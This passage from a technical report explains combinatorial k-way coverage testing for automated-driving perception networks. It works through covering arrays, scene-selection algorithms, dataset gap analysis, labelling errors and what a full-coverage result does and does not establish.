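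With unequal weights, some scene classes need more data points than others. If value 2 has weight 3 in the first and third dimensions and every other value has weight 1, each of the three complete scene classes with both of these values needs 9 data points. All 27 classes together need 75, of which the suite supplies 5, so coverage is 1/15 (the paper prints 1/13).

Cheng and colleagues also allow adding the weights or taking the largest instead of multiplying them. For rain with a curve, adding would require 5 images and taking the largest would require 3, compared with 6 for multiplying. With multiplication, the number of images required rises steeply with k. For example, a combination of three values of weight 3 requires 27 images. If β is the largest weight, the total number required is at most C(n, k) · v^k · β^k.

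The mathematical literature has a simpler version. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, a 2025 paper on finding the smallest possible arrays, also deals with arrays with an index λ, in which every combination must appear at least λ times. This corresponds to giving every combination the same need. Neither version measures how much the images differ, so six consecutive frames from one video of a rainy curve satisfy a need of 6, even though the tester may learn little more from them than from one frame.

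### An example with six dimensions

For their detector of cars ahead, Cheng and colleagues describe each scene by six dimensions:

- weather: sunny, cloudy or rainy
- shape of the road: straight or curvy
- number of lanes in the direction of travel: one or two
- lane in which the car is driving: lane 1 or lane 2
- car ahead: no or yes
- oncoming car: no or yes

Weather has three values and the other five dimensions have two each, which gives 3 × 2⁵ = 96 scene classes. A quarter of these place the car in lane 2 of a one-lane road, which is impossible, so 72 remain. Weather forms 6 value pairs with each of the other five dimensions, or 30. Those five dimensions can be paired with each other in ten ways, with 4 value pairs each, which adds 40. Of the 70 value pairs, only "one lane, lane 2" is impossible, so 69 are feasible.

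The researchers started with five existing images, and their program proposed six more scenes to make the suite contain every feasible pair. For each proposed scene, a plug-in for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, set the weather, the other road users and the camera angle, and took a snapshot from the simulated car. A second network could turn the simulator's outline of the objects into an image close to a photograph.

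Based on a count of the entries in the paper's coverage tables, the five original images covered 30 of the 69 pairs. The first generated scene, an empty, straight, two-lane road in sunshine with the car in lane 2, added 12 more, while the sixth added only one, a curve in sunshine. These counts are approximate because the tables are inconsistent about whether two of the original images show an oncoming car.

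### Seven scenes are enough

A tester starting without the five existing images could reach the same coverage with seven scenes instead of eleven. The following suite was calculated for this report and is not from the paper. Each scene's code gives the initial of the weather, then the other five dimensions in the order listed above, with 0 for the first value and 1 for the second.

| Code | Weather | Road | Lanes | Car's lane | Car ahead | Oncoming car | New pairs |
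|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S00000 | sunny | straight | 1 | 1 | no | no | 15 |
| S11111 | sunny | curvy | 2 | 2 | yes | yes | 15 |
| C10011 | cloudy | curvy | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | 11 |
| C01100 | cloudy | straight | 2 | 2 | no | no | 11 |
| R11000 | rainy | curvy | 2 | 1 | no | no | 8 |
| R00010 | rainy | straight | 1 | 1 | yes | no | 5 |
| R01101 | rainy | straight | 2 | 2 | no | yes | 4 |

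The last column adds up to 69, so the suite contains every feasible pair.

Six scenes cannot do this. Each weather has to appear at least twice, once with a straight road and once with a curve, so with six scenes each weather would appear in exactly two. Those two scenes would have to differ in all five other dimensions, or the weather would miss some value. One would therefore show a one-lane road and the other a two-lane road. The car has to be in lane 1 on the one-lane road, so it would be in lane 2 on the two-lane road. This holds for sunny, cloudy and rainy scenes alike, so no scene would show the ordinary situation of a car in lane 1 of a two-lane road.

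The suite covers every feasible pair, but its seven scenes are about 10% of the 72 feasible classes. Of the 200 triples, 9 contain the impossible pair, and the suite covers 124 of the other 191, or 65%. For example, it never shows a car ahead on a sunny, straight road, although each pair of these conditions appears in some scene. A detector that failed only when all three occurred together would pass every test. By the "simple" measure of Kuhn and colleagues, the suite's 3-way coverage is 0%, because none of the 20 sets of three dimensions appears in all its feasible combinations.

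### Choosing the next scene

For k = 1, choosing scenes is easy. The tester gives each new scene a missing value in every dimension that still has one, so the number of new scenes needed equals the largest number of values missing from any one dimension. For larger k, a value that helps cover one combination can prevent the scene from covering another. With k = 2, for example, making a scene rainy may complete one missing pair but rule out another in that scene.

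Most programs make a greedy choice, meaning that they look for the scene that adds the most missing combinations, add it, and start again. Cheng and colleagues find this scene with a 0-1 integer program. This is an optimisation problem in which each variable must be 0 or 1, the rules are linear inequalities, and a standard solver (they used IBM's CPLEX) looks for the assignment with the highest total. For pairs, with weights of 1, it works as follows:

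1. The program creates a variable for each value of each dimension, which is 1 if the new scene has that value. The six-dimension example has 3 + 5 × 2 = 13 such variables.
2. The variables of each dimension must add up to 1, so that the scene gets exactly one weather, one road shape and so on.
3. For each missing pair, the program creates another variable, p, which should be 1 only if the new scene contains the pair. If x and y are the variables of the two values, the rule is 0 ≤ x + y − 2p ≤ 1.
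4. Constraints become further inequalities. For the lanes, the variables for "one lane" and "lane 2" may add up to at most 1.
5. The solver maximises the sum of all the p variables, which is the number of missing pairs that the scene adds.
6. The program reads off the scene's values, updates the list of missing pairs and repeats the procedure until the list is empty.

The inequality in step 3 encodes a logical "and", making p equal 1 exactly when x and y are both 1. If both are 1, 2 − 2p must be at most 1, so p must be 1. If only one is 1, 1 − 2p must be at least 0, so p must be 0. If both are 0, −2p must be at least 0, so p must again be 0. For larger k, the program adds up k value variables, subtracts k times p, and requires the result to lie between 0 and k − 1.

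The last row of the seven-scene table shows one round of this process. The first six scenes leave four pairs uncovered: rain with lane 2, rain with an oncoming car, a straight road with an oncoming car, and an oncoming car with no car ahead. The solver can set all four p variables to 1 with rain, a straight road, lane 2, no car ahead and an oncoming car. The constraint then requires a two-lane road, which gives the scene R01101.

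When combinations have weights, each one stays on the list until it has all the images its weight requires. The solver's objective still counts each listed combination once, whether it lacks one image or ten. Cheng and colleagues suggest favouring combinations with higher weights when full coverage cannot be achieved.

General-purpose tools mostly use faster rules of thumb. Kampel describes two families of these, AETG and IPO. AETG, which Bellcore developed in the 1990s, builds the array one row at a time, trying to cover as many missing combinations as it can with each new test. IPO starts with a few dimensions and adds the others one at a time. For each new dimension, it first extends every existing test with a value chosen to cover as many new combinations as possible, then adds tests for any combinations still missing. IPO suits a model that gains a dimension later, because the old abstract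 tests stay in use.

Qin and colleagues list ACTS and PICT among the generators that turn the model and a chosen k into abstract tests. The 2017 paper *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* notes that NIST also keeps an online database of finished arrays. These save computation, but a tester with constraints would have to adapt them. The CCM tool that Kuhn and colleagues describe measures the coverage of an existing suite without generating tests.

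Greedy methods don't guarantee the smallest test suite. Kampel compares them with an exact search by Hnich and colleagues on triples of on/off dimensions. For 11 dimensions, the exact search found an array of 12 tests in 0.7 seconds, while two greedy methods produced arrays of 18 and 20. For 12 dimensions, the exact search ended without an array after 270 seconds, while the greedy methods produced arrays of 19 and 21 in at most 0.27 seconds. The exact search ran on an older computer, so the times are only roughly comparable. Six extra tests may take a fraction of a second in ordinary software testing, but when each test requires finding or rendering a suitable image, a longer search for a smaller suite can be worthwhile.

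### Why the suite grows slowly

A suite with full pair coverage grows very slowly as the modeller adds dimensions. For on/off dimensions without constraints, *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the exact minimum number of tests. For n dimensions, it is the smallest N for which n is at most C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉), where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up.

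| Tests | Most on/off dimensions with all pairs |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 15 |
| 8 | 35 |
| 9 | 56 |
| 10 | 126 |

Ten tests thus contain every pair of values for 126 on/off dimensions, which have about 8.5 × 10³⁷ scene classes. Four dimensions need only five tests. One test has all four dimensions on, and each of the others has only one on, a different one each time. For any two dimensions, the first test has both on, two tests each have a different one of the pair on and the other off, and the remaining two tests have both off.

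The table also gives a minimum for triples in the six-dimension example. A suite that covers every triple must include, for each weather, every pair of values from the other dimensions. Four of those dimensions (road shape, number of lanes, car ahead and oncoming car) are two-valued with no constraints among them, and covering their pairs takes at least five scenes per weather. Covering all triples therefore takes at least 15 scenes, compared with seven for all pairs.

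Growth stays slow for dimensions with more values, and the 20 dimensions with three values each show why. Any particular pair occurs in one ninth of all possible scenes. The average scene therefore contains one ninth of the pairs that a suite still lacks, and at least one scene contains that many. A program that always picks the scene with the most missing pairs leaves at most 8/9 of them uncovered after each test. Starting from 1,710 pairs, none are left after 64 tests, because 1,710 × (8/9)^64 is less than one. Kampel proves the general version of this guarantee, for any k and for dimensions with different numbers of values.

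The number of tests guaranteed to suffice rises from 64 to 76 with 40 dimensions, and to 88 with 80. Doubling the dimensions roughly quadruples the number of pairs to cover. Each round leaves at most 8/9 of the remaining pairs uncovered, so about 12 more rounds offset the increase. The suite size therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. Real suites can be much smaller, because the guarantee assumes the worst case in every round.

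Increasing k requires more tests. For triples, the same calculation guarantees full coverage only after 274 tests, since each triple occurs in just 1/27 of all scenes. *Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016) cites a general bound that, in the notation used here, grows like (k − 1) · v^k · log n, and describes it as not far from the best possible for large n. Adding dimensions therefore requires few extra tests, but dividing every dimension more finely or raising k makes the suite grow quickly.

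A large test suite can miss pairs of values if nobody designed it for coverage. Kuhn and colleagues report on 7,489 tests that engineers wrote to check normal operation, faults and performance in spacecraft software with 82 variables. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests included every combination of values. Two of the variables have six values each, so a suite that covers all pairs needs at least 36 tests. By Kampel's guarantee, about 420 tests would be enough if no constraints ruled out any combinations.

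When a team cannot run even a small array, it can aim for partial coverage. Sarkar and colleagues show that the bound on the number of tests drops significantly if a suite contains all combinations for most sets of k dimensions, or most combinations for every set. In tests of a driving system, the first approach could leave weather and lighting poorly covered, whereas the second guarantees that the suite has most of their combinations.

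### What is hard to compute

Constraints make it difficult to count the scene classes. In the six-dimension example, one subtraction is enough, but with dozens of overlapping rules a program has to work out how many of billions of classes satisfy all of them. Cheng and colleagues point out that this amounts to counting the solutions of a logical formula, so the exact share of scene classes in a suite is #P-hard to compute. A #P-hard problem is at least as difficult as any problem in #P, a family of counting problems. No known method solves such problems in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size.

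Computing k-way coverage for a fixed k is easier. The program checks at most C(n, k) · v^k combinations, 1,710 for the pairs above, and determines for each whether any feasible scene contains it. Looking the combination up in the list of constraints is not enough, because several constraints together can rule out a combination that none of them mentions. For example, if one rule is that rain makes the street wet and another is that a wet street reflects, then rain without a reflection is impossible.

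Each of these questions is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is quick to check given a solution, here a feasible scene. Cheng and colleagues therefore place k-way coverage in NP. Strictly, calculating coverage requires answering many NP questions, some of which have the answer "no", but modern solvers often handle such questions well. Without constraints, there are no such questions to answer, and the calculation takes polynomial time.

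Cheng and colleagues prove that finding the best next scene is NP-hard for weighted triples, even without constraints. They show that a program that could always find it quickly could also solve 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three variables each. The proof turns each variable into a dimension with the values 0 for false, 1 for true and 2 for "irrelevant", and gives the value 2 a weight of zero. Each clause becomes an existing test that contains the one triple that violates the clause and 2 everywhere else. For "x or not y or z", this test has x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0. A new scene can add an uncovered triple with nonzero weight in every set of three dimensions only if it avoids the value 2 and all the violating triples, and such a scene satisfies every clause.

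This proof depends on the zero weight, which lets the existing tests contain one relevant triple each, whereas a test in an ordinary suite contains a triple for every set of three dimensions. According to Kampel, no one has determined how hard the unweighted problem is for a partly finished covering array. A related problem, in which the missing combinations can be any list, is NP-complete, but not every list can arise from an actual suite. Cheng and colleagues' introduction also describes their result as being about the smallest complete suite, while the proof is about adding a single scene.

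Many papers also call the problem of finding the smallest covering array NP-hard, but Kampel traces the claim to a result about a different problem, in which the tester can choose which sets of dimensions to cover. The formula above solves the smallest-array problem quickly for pairs of on/off dimensions. The difficulty of all other cases without constraints is unknown.

Forbidden pairs make finding the smallest covering array NP-hard, even for on/off dimensions. If every dimension has three or more values, Kampel's survey shows that even deciding whether any scene avoids a given list of forbidden pairs is NP-complete. These results describe the worst case, and a driving model with a few simple rules may be much easier. For on/off dimensions with forbidden pairs, Serra and colleagues developed what they describe as the first exact algorithm based on integer programming, along with a faster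 heuristic that often finds the smallest possible array.

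## Checking driving datasets for missing combinations

Developers of driving systems usually have a large collection of images before anyone models the driving conditions. A coverage program can treat these images as existing tests, list the combinations of conditions they lack, and propose abstract tests to fill the gaps. Approval of automated vehicles may come to depend on similar checks. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) reports that a proposed framework for type approval requires test scenarios that adequately cover the operational design domain (ODD), and that developers commonly base such scenarios on driving data.

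*SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as how completely a dataset includes the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. In 2020, Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch used a narrower measure, the coverage of pairs of values, on one scenario of their own and two public datasets.

### Random images miss the last pairs

For the ten-dimension model of a pedestrian at a junction, the generator PICT produced 21 tests that contain all 321 feasible pairs. Covering the feasible triples took 73 tests, combinations of four took 210, and combinations of eight took 4,393, which is almost half of the 9,216 feasible scene classes.

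The team already had eight similar simulated scenarios, which contained 175 of the pairs, or 54.5%. PICT can take existing tests as "seeds" and add only the tests needed to cover the missing pairs, which in this case took 15. The resulting suite has 23 tests, two more than a suite built from scratch, but the team would have to produce only 15 new images instead of 21.

To imitate data collection without a plan, Gladisch and colleagues also drew random scenes from the model, 100 times for each suite size. Suites of 21 random scenes missed about 28.5 pairs, and suites of 50 missed about 3.2. Suites of 100 usually contained every pair but sometimes lacked one or two.

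The last few pairs take so long to appear because some pairs are much rarer than others. If every value is equally likely, a given street condition and a given time of day occur together in one scene out of 20. The chance that 21 random scenes all lack this pair is 0.95²¹, or 34%. For a pair of yes-or-no values, the chance is 0.75²¹, or 0.2%. Adding up these chances for all 323 pairs in the model without constraints gives an expected 29.7 missing pairs after 21 scenes, 3.2 after 50 and 0.15 after 100, close to what the experiment found.

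On real roads, some conditions are far more common than others. In the large driving dataset used in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), about 84% of the data comes from daytime, 9% from night and 7% from twilight. About 70% shows dry roads, 25% wet roads and 5% snow or ice. If lighting and road surface were independent, snow or ice at night would make up 0.45% of the data, and a tester would need about 660 random images for a 95% chance of getting at least one example. Long winter nights probably make the true share somewhat higher. But consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 660 frames from a few drives would not be enough.

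### Adding a dimension later

Gladisch and colleagues also tested what happens when a model grows. PICT covered their road model with 185 tests and their lane model with 210. The combined model had 1.8 × 10¹² states and 6,604 pairs, and PICT needed 420 tests to cover it. Adding road friction with four values raised the number of pairs to 7,088, but a suite generated from scratch still had 420 tests because each scene could also include a friction value.

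If the old tests are kept and all count as "normal" friction, they cover 121 of the 484 new pairs, and PICT needed 63 more tests to cover the other 363. This is the worst case, because every old test has the same friction value. When Gladisch and colleagues instead assigned friction values to the old tests at random, nine of ten trials needed no new tests and the tenth needed one.

### What the dataset percentages measure

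The two public datasets lacked detailed scene descriptions, so Gladisch and colleagues used maps that assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. Each class became a dimension with two values, present or absent.

| Images | Number of images | Dimensions | Pairs | 2-way coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
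| Audi | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

These models have no dimension for weather or lighting. The closest is an Audi class called "rain dirt", which is among the three classes with the most gaps. A dataset filmed entirely on dry summer afternoons could score almost as high as the Audi set, even though it couldn't be used to test detection in rain, in fog or at night.

The Cityscapes figures also depend on the labelling scheme. Three of the 34 classes never vary, because the recording car's own body and the area outside the region of interest appear in every image and number plates appear in none. These three classes account for 195 of the roughly 229 pairs missing from the training images. Without them, coverage would be about 98% for training and 90% for validation. Three of the four tests that PICT generated to complete the training set require an image in which the recording car is not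 visible, which would mean moving the camera rather than driving somewhere new. The lack of tunnels in the validation images, however, is a real gap.

Conventional test suites cover similar percentages of pairs, but their coverage falls quickly for larger combinations. NIST's *coverage examples* include a spacecraft control suite that was designed without covering arrays and contains 94.0% of pairs, 83.1% of triples and 53.6% of combinations of five. Gladisch and colleagues give no figures for triples in the driving datasets, and one cannot infer them from the coverage of pairs.

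### From an abstract test to an image

Once the program has listed the missing combinations, someone has to obtain images of them. Gladisch and colleagues suggest either synthesising the images or giving drivers the list to guide targeted test drives.

A targeted drive produces real photographs, but the team has to wait for the weather, and people still have to draw the correct boxes. The team also cannot control conditions outside the model. If all the pictures of icy evenings come from one street on one evening, a failure may be due to that street rather than to ice or dusk. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) compares existing datasets with the ODDs of a heavy lorry and a tram in the same city, and recommends first collecting the missing scenarios that matter to both, which can make each drive more useful.

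A simulator lets the tester set each condition exactly and supplies the correct bounding boxes, but its rendering can make test results misleading. A detector may fail because simulated raindrops look unrealistic, or pass because simulated fog is too uniform. Simulated traffic can also differ from real traffic. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared scenes from the simulator CARLA with real ones from the Argoverse dataset. A pattern in which four road users meet at an intersection and one pulls out of its lane occurred in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Following another vehicle was more common in the simulator (42.3% against 31.8%). A measure that checks only whether a pattern occurs at least once would count both as covered in both datasets.

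The third option is to have a neural network generate the image. Developers of self-driving vehicles have begun to do this. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a synthetic scene that Nuro generated from a written description to fill a gap in coverage. A generated image can look more like a photograph than a rendered one, but the network may leave out something in the description or move a pedestrian so that the box no longer fits. Someone therefore has to check whether the concrete test matches the abstract one.

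*WM-Cov* (2026) measures coverage for simulations in which a learned model generates how the scene unfolds. One of its six coverage dimensions is validity, meaning whether the result is admissible as test evidence. The final score is a weighted average of the coverage of individual values and the coverage of selected pairs, which can hide missing pairs. With equal weights, a suite that contains every individual value but only 60% of the selected pairs scores 80%.

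### Labels, and what their errors do to coverage

Coverage is only as accurate as the labels. Labelling every image in a large collection by hand is expensive, so developers increasingly use vision-language models, which give written answers to written questions about an image. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding with Multimodal Large Language Models for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a GPT model was modestly better at labelling traffic scenes than Gemini, Llama and Pixtral, but all four had room for improvement.

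*AnchorReasoning* (2026) compares labels from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, with human labels on 7,450 frames. The two sets of labels agreed on time of day in every frame, on weather in 83.57% and on road structure in 82.32%. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the human labels may be ambiguous.

Averages like these can hide much worse results for particular combinations. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) tested the same model on 800 frames, 100 for each pairing of four weather conditions with day or night. The model labelled light fog correctly in 56% of the daytime frames but only 9% of the night frames, even though "fog" counted as correct for both light and dense fog. A developer who relied on these labels would conclude that the collection had almost no nights with light fog, and might send out cars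 to record scenes already in the collection.

Wrong labels can also make a missing combination appear covered, and tests of labelling models do not always measure such errors. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Molmo by recall, the share of the conditions actually present that a model reports. A model that reported rain in every image would have perfect recall for rain, and every pair that includes rain would soon appear covered.

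If two labels are each right for 95% of images and their errors are independent, both are right for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images, so about one image in ten counts towards the wrong pair. If the errors are not independent, both labels are right for between 90% and 95% of images. The pedestrian model has ten dimensions, and ten labels with the same accuracy and independent errors would all be right for only about 60% of images.

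The errors do most damage to rare pairs. Take 10,000 images with the shares of night and snow given above, and two yes-or-no labels that are each right 95% of the time:

| What the image shows | Images | Expected number labelled "night, snow or ice" |
|---|---|---|
| Night with snow or ice | 45 | 40.6 |
| Night without snow or ice | 855 | 40.6 |
| Snow or ice, not at night | 455 | 21.6 |
| Neither | 8,645 | 21.6 |

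Only a third of the roughly 124 images with this pair of labels really show snow or ice at night. If the collection contained no such images, about 88 would still carry both labels, and the program would report the pair as covered. Fixing this takes fairly little work for pairs, because a person only has to check images for each rare pair until they find one that is labelled correctly. The thousands of images of sunny motorways don't need perfect labels.

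### Comparing training data with test data

So far, coverage has compared a dataset with everything the model of conditions allows. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) compare two datasets with each other instead. Their set-difference coverage is

combinations in A that are absent from B ÷ combinations in A

If A is the test data and B is the training data, a value of 0 means that every combination in the test data also appears in the training data, and 1 means that none does.

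Suppose the training images show a clear day on a straight road, a clear night on a straight road, and a rainy day on a curve. The test images show a rainy night on a straight road and a clear day on a curve. The test images contain six pairs, and three of them never occur in training: rain at night, rain on a straight road, and a curve in clear weather. The set-difference coverage is therefore 50%. In the other direction, five of the eight training pairs are missing from the test images, which gives 62.5%.

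Lanus and colleagues applied the measure to networks that decide whether a satellite image contains an aeroplane, using one set of images from Southern California and another from Northern California. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* gives the sets' sizes as 21,151 and 10,849 images, and slides from a systems engineering research centre, SERC (2020), identify the southern set as the larger one. The network trained on the southern images lost accuracy on the northern ones, but the network trained on the northern images lost none on the southern ones, even though it had about half as many training images.

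The pairs explain this better than the number of images does. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that the northern set contained 98% of the pairs in the southern set, while the southern set contained only 88% of those in the northern set. The set-difference coverage was therefore 2% in the direction where accuracy did not fall and 12% in the direction where it did. However, this result comes from only two regions, and a measure unrelated to accuracy would have a 50% chance of picking the worse direction.

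An experiment that deliberately changes the training data gives better evidence. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes such an experiment on another set of satellite images of aircraft. For each combination, the researchers trained a new network from scratch on images without it, then tested that network on images with and without it. They kept the training set size and network design the same. Leaving out combinations that involved image resolution, type of landscape or hour of day affected both recall and precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real). Season affected only recall, and the satellite's viewing angle affected neither. A team could use such results to drop dimensions that make no difference, although training a new network for every combination takes a lot of computing.

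### A test with rotated digits

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) examined whether new combinations make images harder to classify. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. Each image had four labels: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and a region assigned by an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. To define the regions, they reduced those numbers to two and divided the resulting plane into 25 squares.

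| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from training | Accuracy, images with no new pair | Accuracy, images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

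At every angle, the network did worse on images with a pair of values that it had not seen in training, so a tester can use new pairs to pick out difficult images. But the network can also do badly on images without new pairs. At 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 images contained only familiar pairs, and the network misclassified 79% of them.

The figures for whole datasets are harder to interpret. The share of the rotated images' pairs that are new to the network stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy collapses, although one would expect it to rise. Only the reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rises steadily. This relationship disappeared in early experiments when Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder's regions, because loops and darkness hardly change when a digit is rotated. The relationship therefore depended on a label that another network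 had derived from the images.

Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal to Li and colleagues, who criticised coverage measures for neural networks in 2019. Li and colleagues argued that most possible combinations belong to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network, and few to natural ones. Their initial experiments with natural inputs also found no correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs. Cody and colleagues respond that set-difference coverage compares two sets of natural inputs, so impossible or artificial combinations don't enter the calculation. This answers the first objection for their own measure, though they concede that the objection may hold for measures of coverage inside a network. On the second, they say that their results clearly falsify the earlier experiments. However, Li and colleagues measured coverage inside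 a network, while Cody and colleagues measured the coverage of labels for whole images. Cody and colleagues consider the comparison valid because they regard measuring the data as equivalent to measuring a network's input layer. Their experiment shows that some coverage measures can be related to errors, at least for small images of digits.

The same study also used coverage to choose training data. One network was trained on 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees, and another on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both were tested on 30,000 images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. For the second network, 232 of these images contained pairs absent from its training data, compared with 1,337 for the first. The second network classified 85% of its remaining images correctly, and the first 75%. But the second network had a third more training images, and some were rotated by 30 degrees, one of the test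 angles, so better coverage may not explain its higher accuracy.

When Cody and colleagues retrained the original network for rotations of 60, 75 or 90 degrees using only images with new pairs, its accuracy did not improve. Mixing these images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Adding images from the autoencoder regions where new pairs occurred did help, whether or not each image contained a new pair. A developer who finds that a driving dataset lacks rainy curves at night should therefore probably collect ordinary rainy and night-time scenes as well as the missing scenes.

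### How often a combination occurs

Set-difference coverage treats a pair that occurs once in the training data the same as one that occurs ten thousand times. Many faults in conventional software are deterministic, so a single test with the right combination can reveal them. But a neural network learns from repetition, and Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one occurrence in the training data may not influence it. They measured how unevenly combinations occur in training data and how this affects performance.

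In the pilot study, performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose as the imbalance grew. Standard methods for ranking feature importance did not predict which would happen, and adding more data did not always help. The experiments used one public dataset and several classical learning algorithms, so they do not show how a camera-based detector would respond. Still, they give developers reason to count how often each combination occurs and be wary of assuming that a larger dataset with the same mix will solve the problem.

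An aviation study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), first checks whether simulated near-collisions reflect the distribution of conditions in the ODD, and requires more data if they do not. Once the distribution matches, it checks whether the relevant combinations are present. The order matters because adding data to correct the distribution also changes which combinations the dataset contains, which would invalidate an earlier check.

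## What a full-coverage result entitles one to claim

If a team has filled every gap in its dataset and its network passes every test, the team can claim to have tested everything its partition and its choice of k require. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, call test coverage a measure of "relative completeness". With finer classes or a larger k, the same suite might be incomplete.

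It does not yet follow that the network works throughout the ODD. To conclude that from a passed suite with full k-way coverage, the team needs four premises:

1. The dimensions include everything that affects the outcome.
2. All scenes in one class get the same verdict.
3. At most k conditions together trigger any failure. In other words, whenever the network fails on a scene, some combination of k or fewer of the scene's values makes it fail in every scene that contains them.
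4. Each image shows the conditions named in its label, and its verdict is right.

If all four hold, the ODD contains no failure. Suppose the network has passed a suite with full 2-way coverage but misses a cyclist on an icy road one evening. Since the dimensions include everything relevant and scenes in the same class get the same verdict, the network fails on every scene in that class, whatever the street or the colour of the cyclist's coat. At most two of the scene's values are responsible, say "icy" and "evening". This pair occurs on a real road, so it is feasible, and the suite has an image labelled with it. The image does show an icy evening, so the network must fail on it, and the evaluation function must report the failure. But the network passed every test, so the failure we supposed cannot exist. If "icy" alone caused the failure, the same reasoning would apply to any pair that contains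 it.

If no failure takes more than k conditions to trigger, seven passed tests would rule out failures in all 72 feasible scene classes for the car detector with six dimensions. For 20 dimensions with three values each, 64 passed tests would do the same for almost 3.5 billion classes. Without this limit on the number of conditions, a passed test rules out failures only in its own class.

The argument also needs correct constraints, because a suite does not have to contain any scene that a constraint excludes, even wrongly.

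The first two premises overlap, since scenes in one class usually get different verdicts when a dimension is missing. They are worth separating because a missing condition requires a new dimension, while a class that is too broad, such as rain from 7.6 to 50 millimetres per hour, requires splitting a value.

If a premise is false, part of the conclusion may survive:

| What is wrong | What the passed suite still shows |
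|---|---|
| A relevant condition is missing from the model | The conclusion holds for the setting that all test images shared, such as a clean lens. If the setting varied, each combination passed only under the settings its images happened to have. |
| Scenes in one class get different verdicts | The network handled these particular images, and the team left no k-way combination untried. |
| Some failures need more than k conditions | No combination of k or fewer conditions causes a failure by itself. Larger ones may: the seven scenes leave 67 of the 191 feasible triples untested. |
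| Some labels or verdicts are wrong | The conclusion holds for combinations that have at least one correctly labelled and correctly judged image. |

### Conditions that nobody listed

Coverage cannot reveal a missing dimension, because a condition without a label enters neither the numerator nor the denominator. Cheng and Yan give the example of experts who expect a detector to find the vehicle ahead on any straight road in sunny weather, until it misses a white vehicle on a snow-covered road.

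The car detector's model has this gap because it omits snow on the road. Its seven scenes contain all 69 feasible pairs, so coverage is 100%. Adding the dimension "snow on the road", with the values "no" and "yes", raises the number of pairs to 95. The same seven scenes, all without snow, contain 82 of them, so coverage falls to 86% although the images and the network have not changed. Three more images, all with snow, would bring it back to 100%. Cheng and Yan's bound implies that, for pairs, the number of extra tests needed after such a change grows at most in proportion to the number of dimensions.

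Before testing, experts can find some missing conditions by consulting hazard checklists such as CV-HAZOP and the headings in ODD standards, but these cover only what someone has already thought of. Cheng and colleagues themselves describe the experts' criteria as incomplete.

Test results can expose other missing conditions. Cheng and Yan treat a scene class as a "believed" equivalence class as long as all test images in it get the same verdict. If a new image in the class gets a different verdict, either the network is faulty or the classes are too coarse. If the classes are too coarse, the tester can split a value, for instance by separating white vehicles from others, or add a dimension, such as snow. A suite with only one image per class, like the seven scenes, can't produce conflicting verdicts within a class. A team that wants to find missing dimensions this way needs several varied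 images of the same class.

Cheng and Yan prove that adding a dimension always removes the conflict. This is trivially true because they define the new dimension so that the new image has one value and all earlier images have the other. The date of the photograph could remove the conflict as well as snow does. To find the real cause, the tester has to change one thing at a time, for example by rendering the same scene without snow and then with a dark truck.

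Random images from the road can contain conditions that nobody considered, whereas a simulator shows only what someone has programmed. If an unlisted condition is present in 1% of road scenes, a set of 299 random images has a 95% chance of including it. For a condition present in one scene in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 images.

Still rarer conditions may appear only once the system is in use. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, recommend a runtime monitor, software that flags unfamiliar inputs while the system operates. Inputs that pass the monitor but make the system fail give a measure of the remaining risk, and the team can add them to the next test set. Regulators are starting to require something similar. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, draft UN rules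 require manufacturers to monitor their systems in operation, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards.

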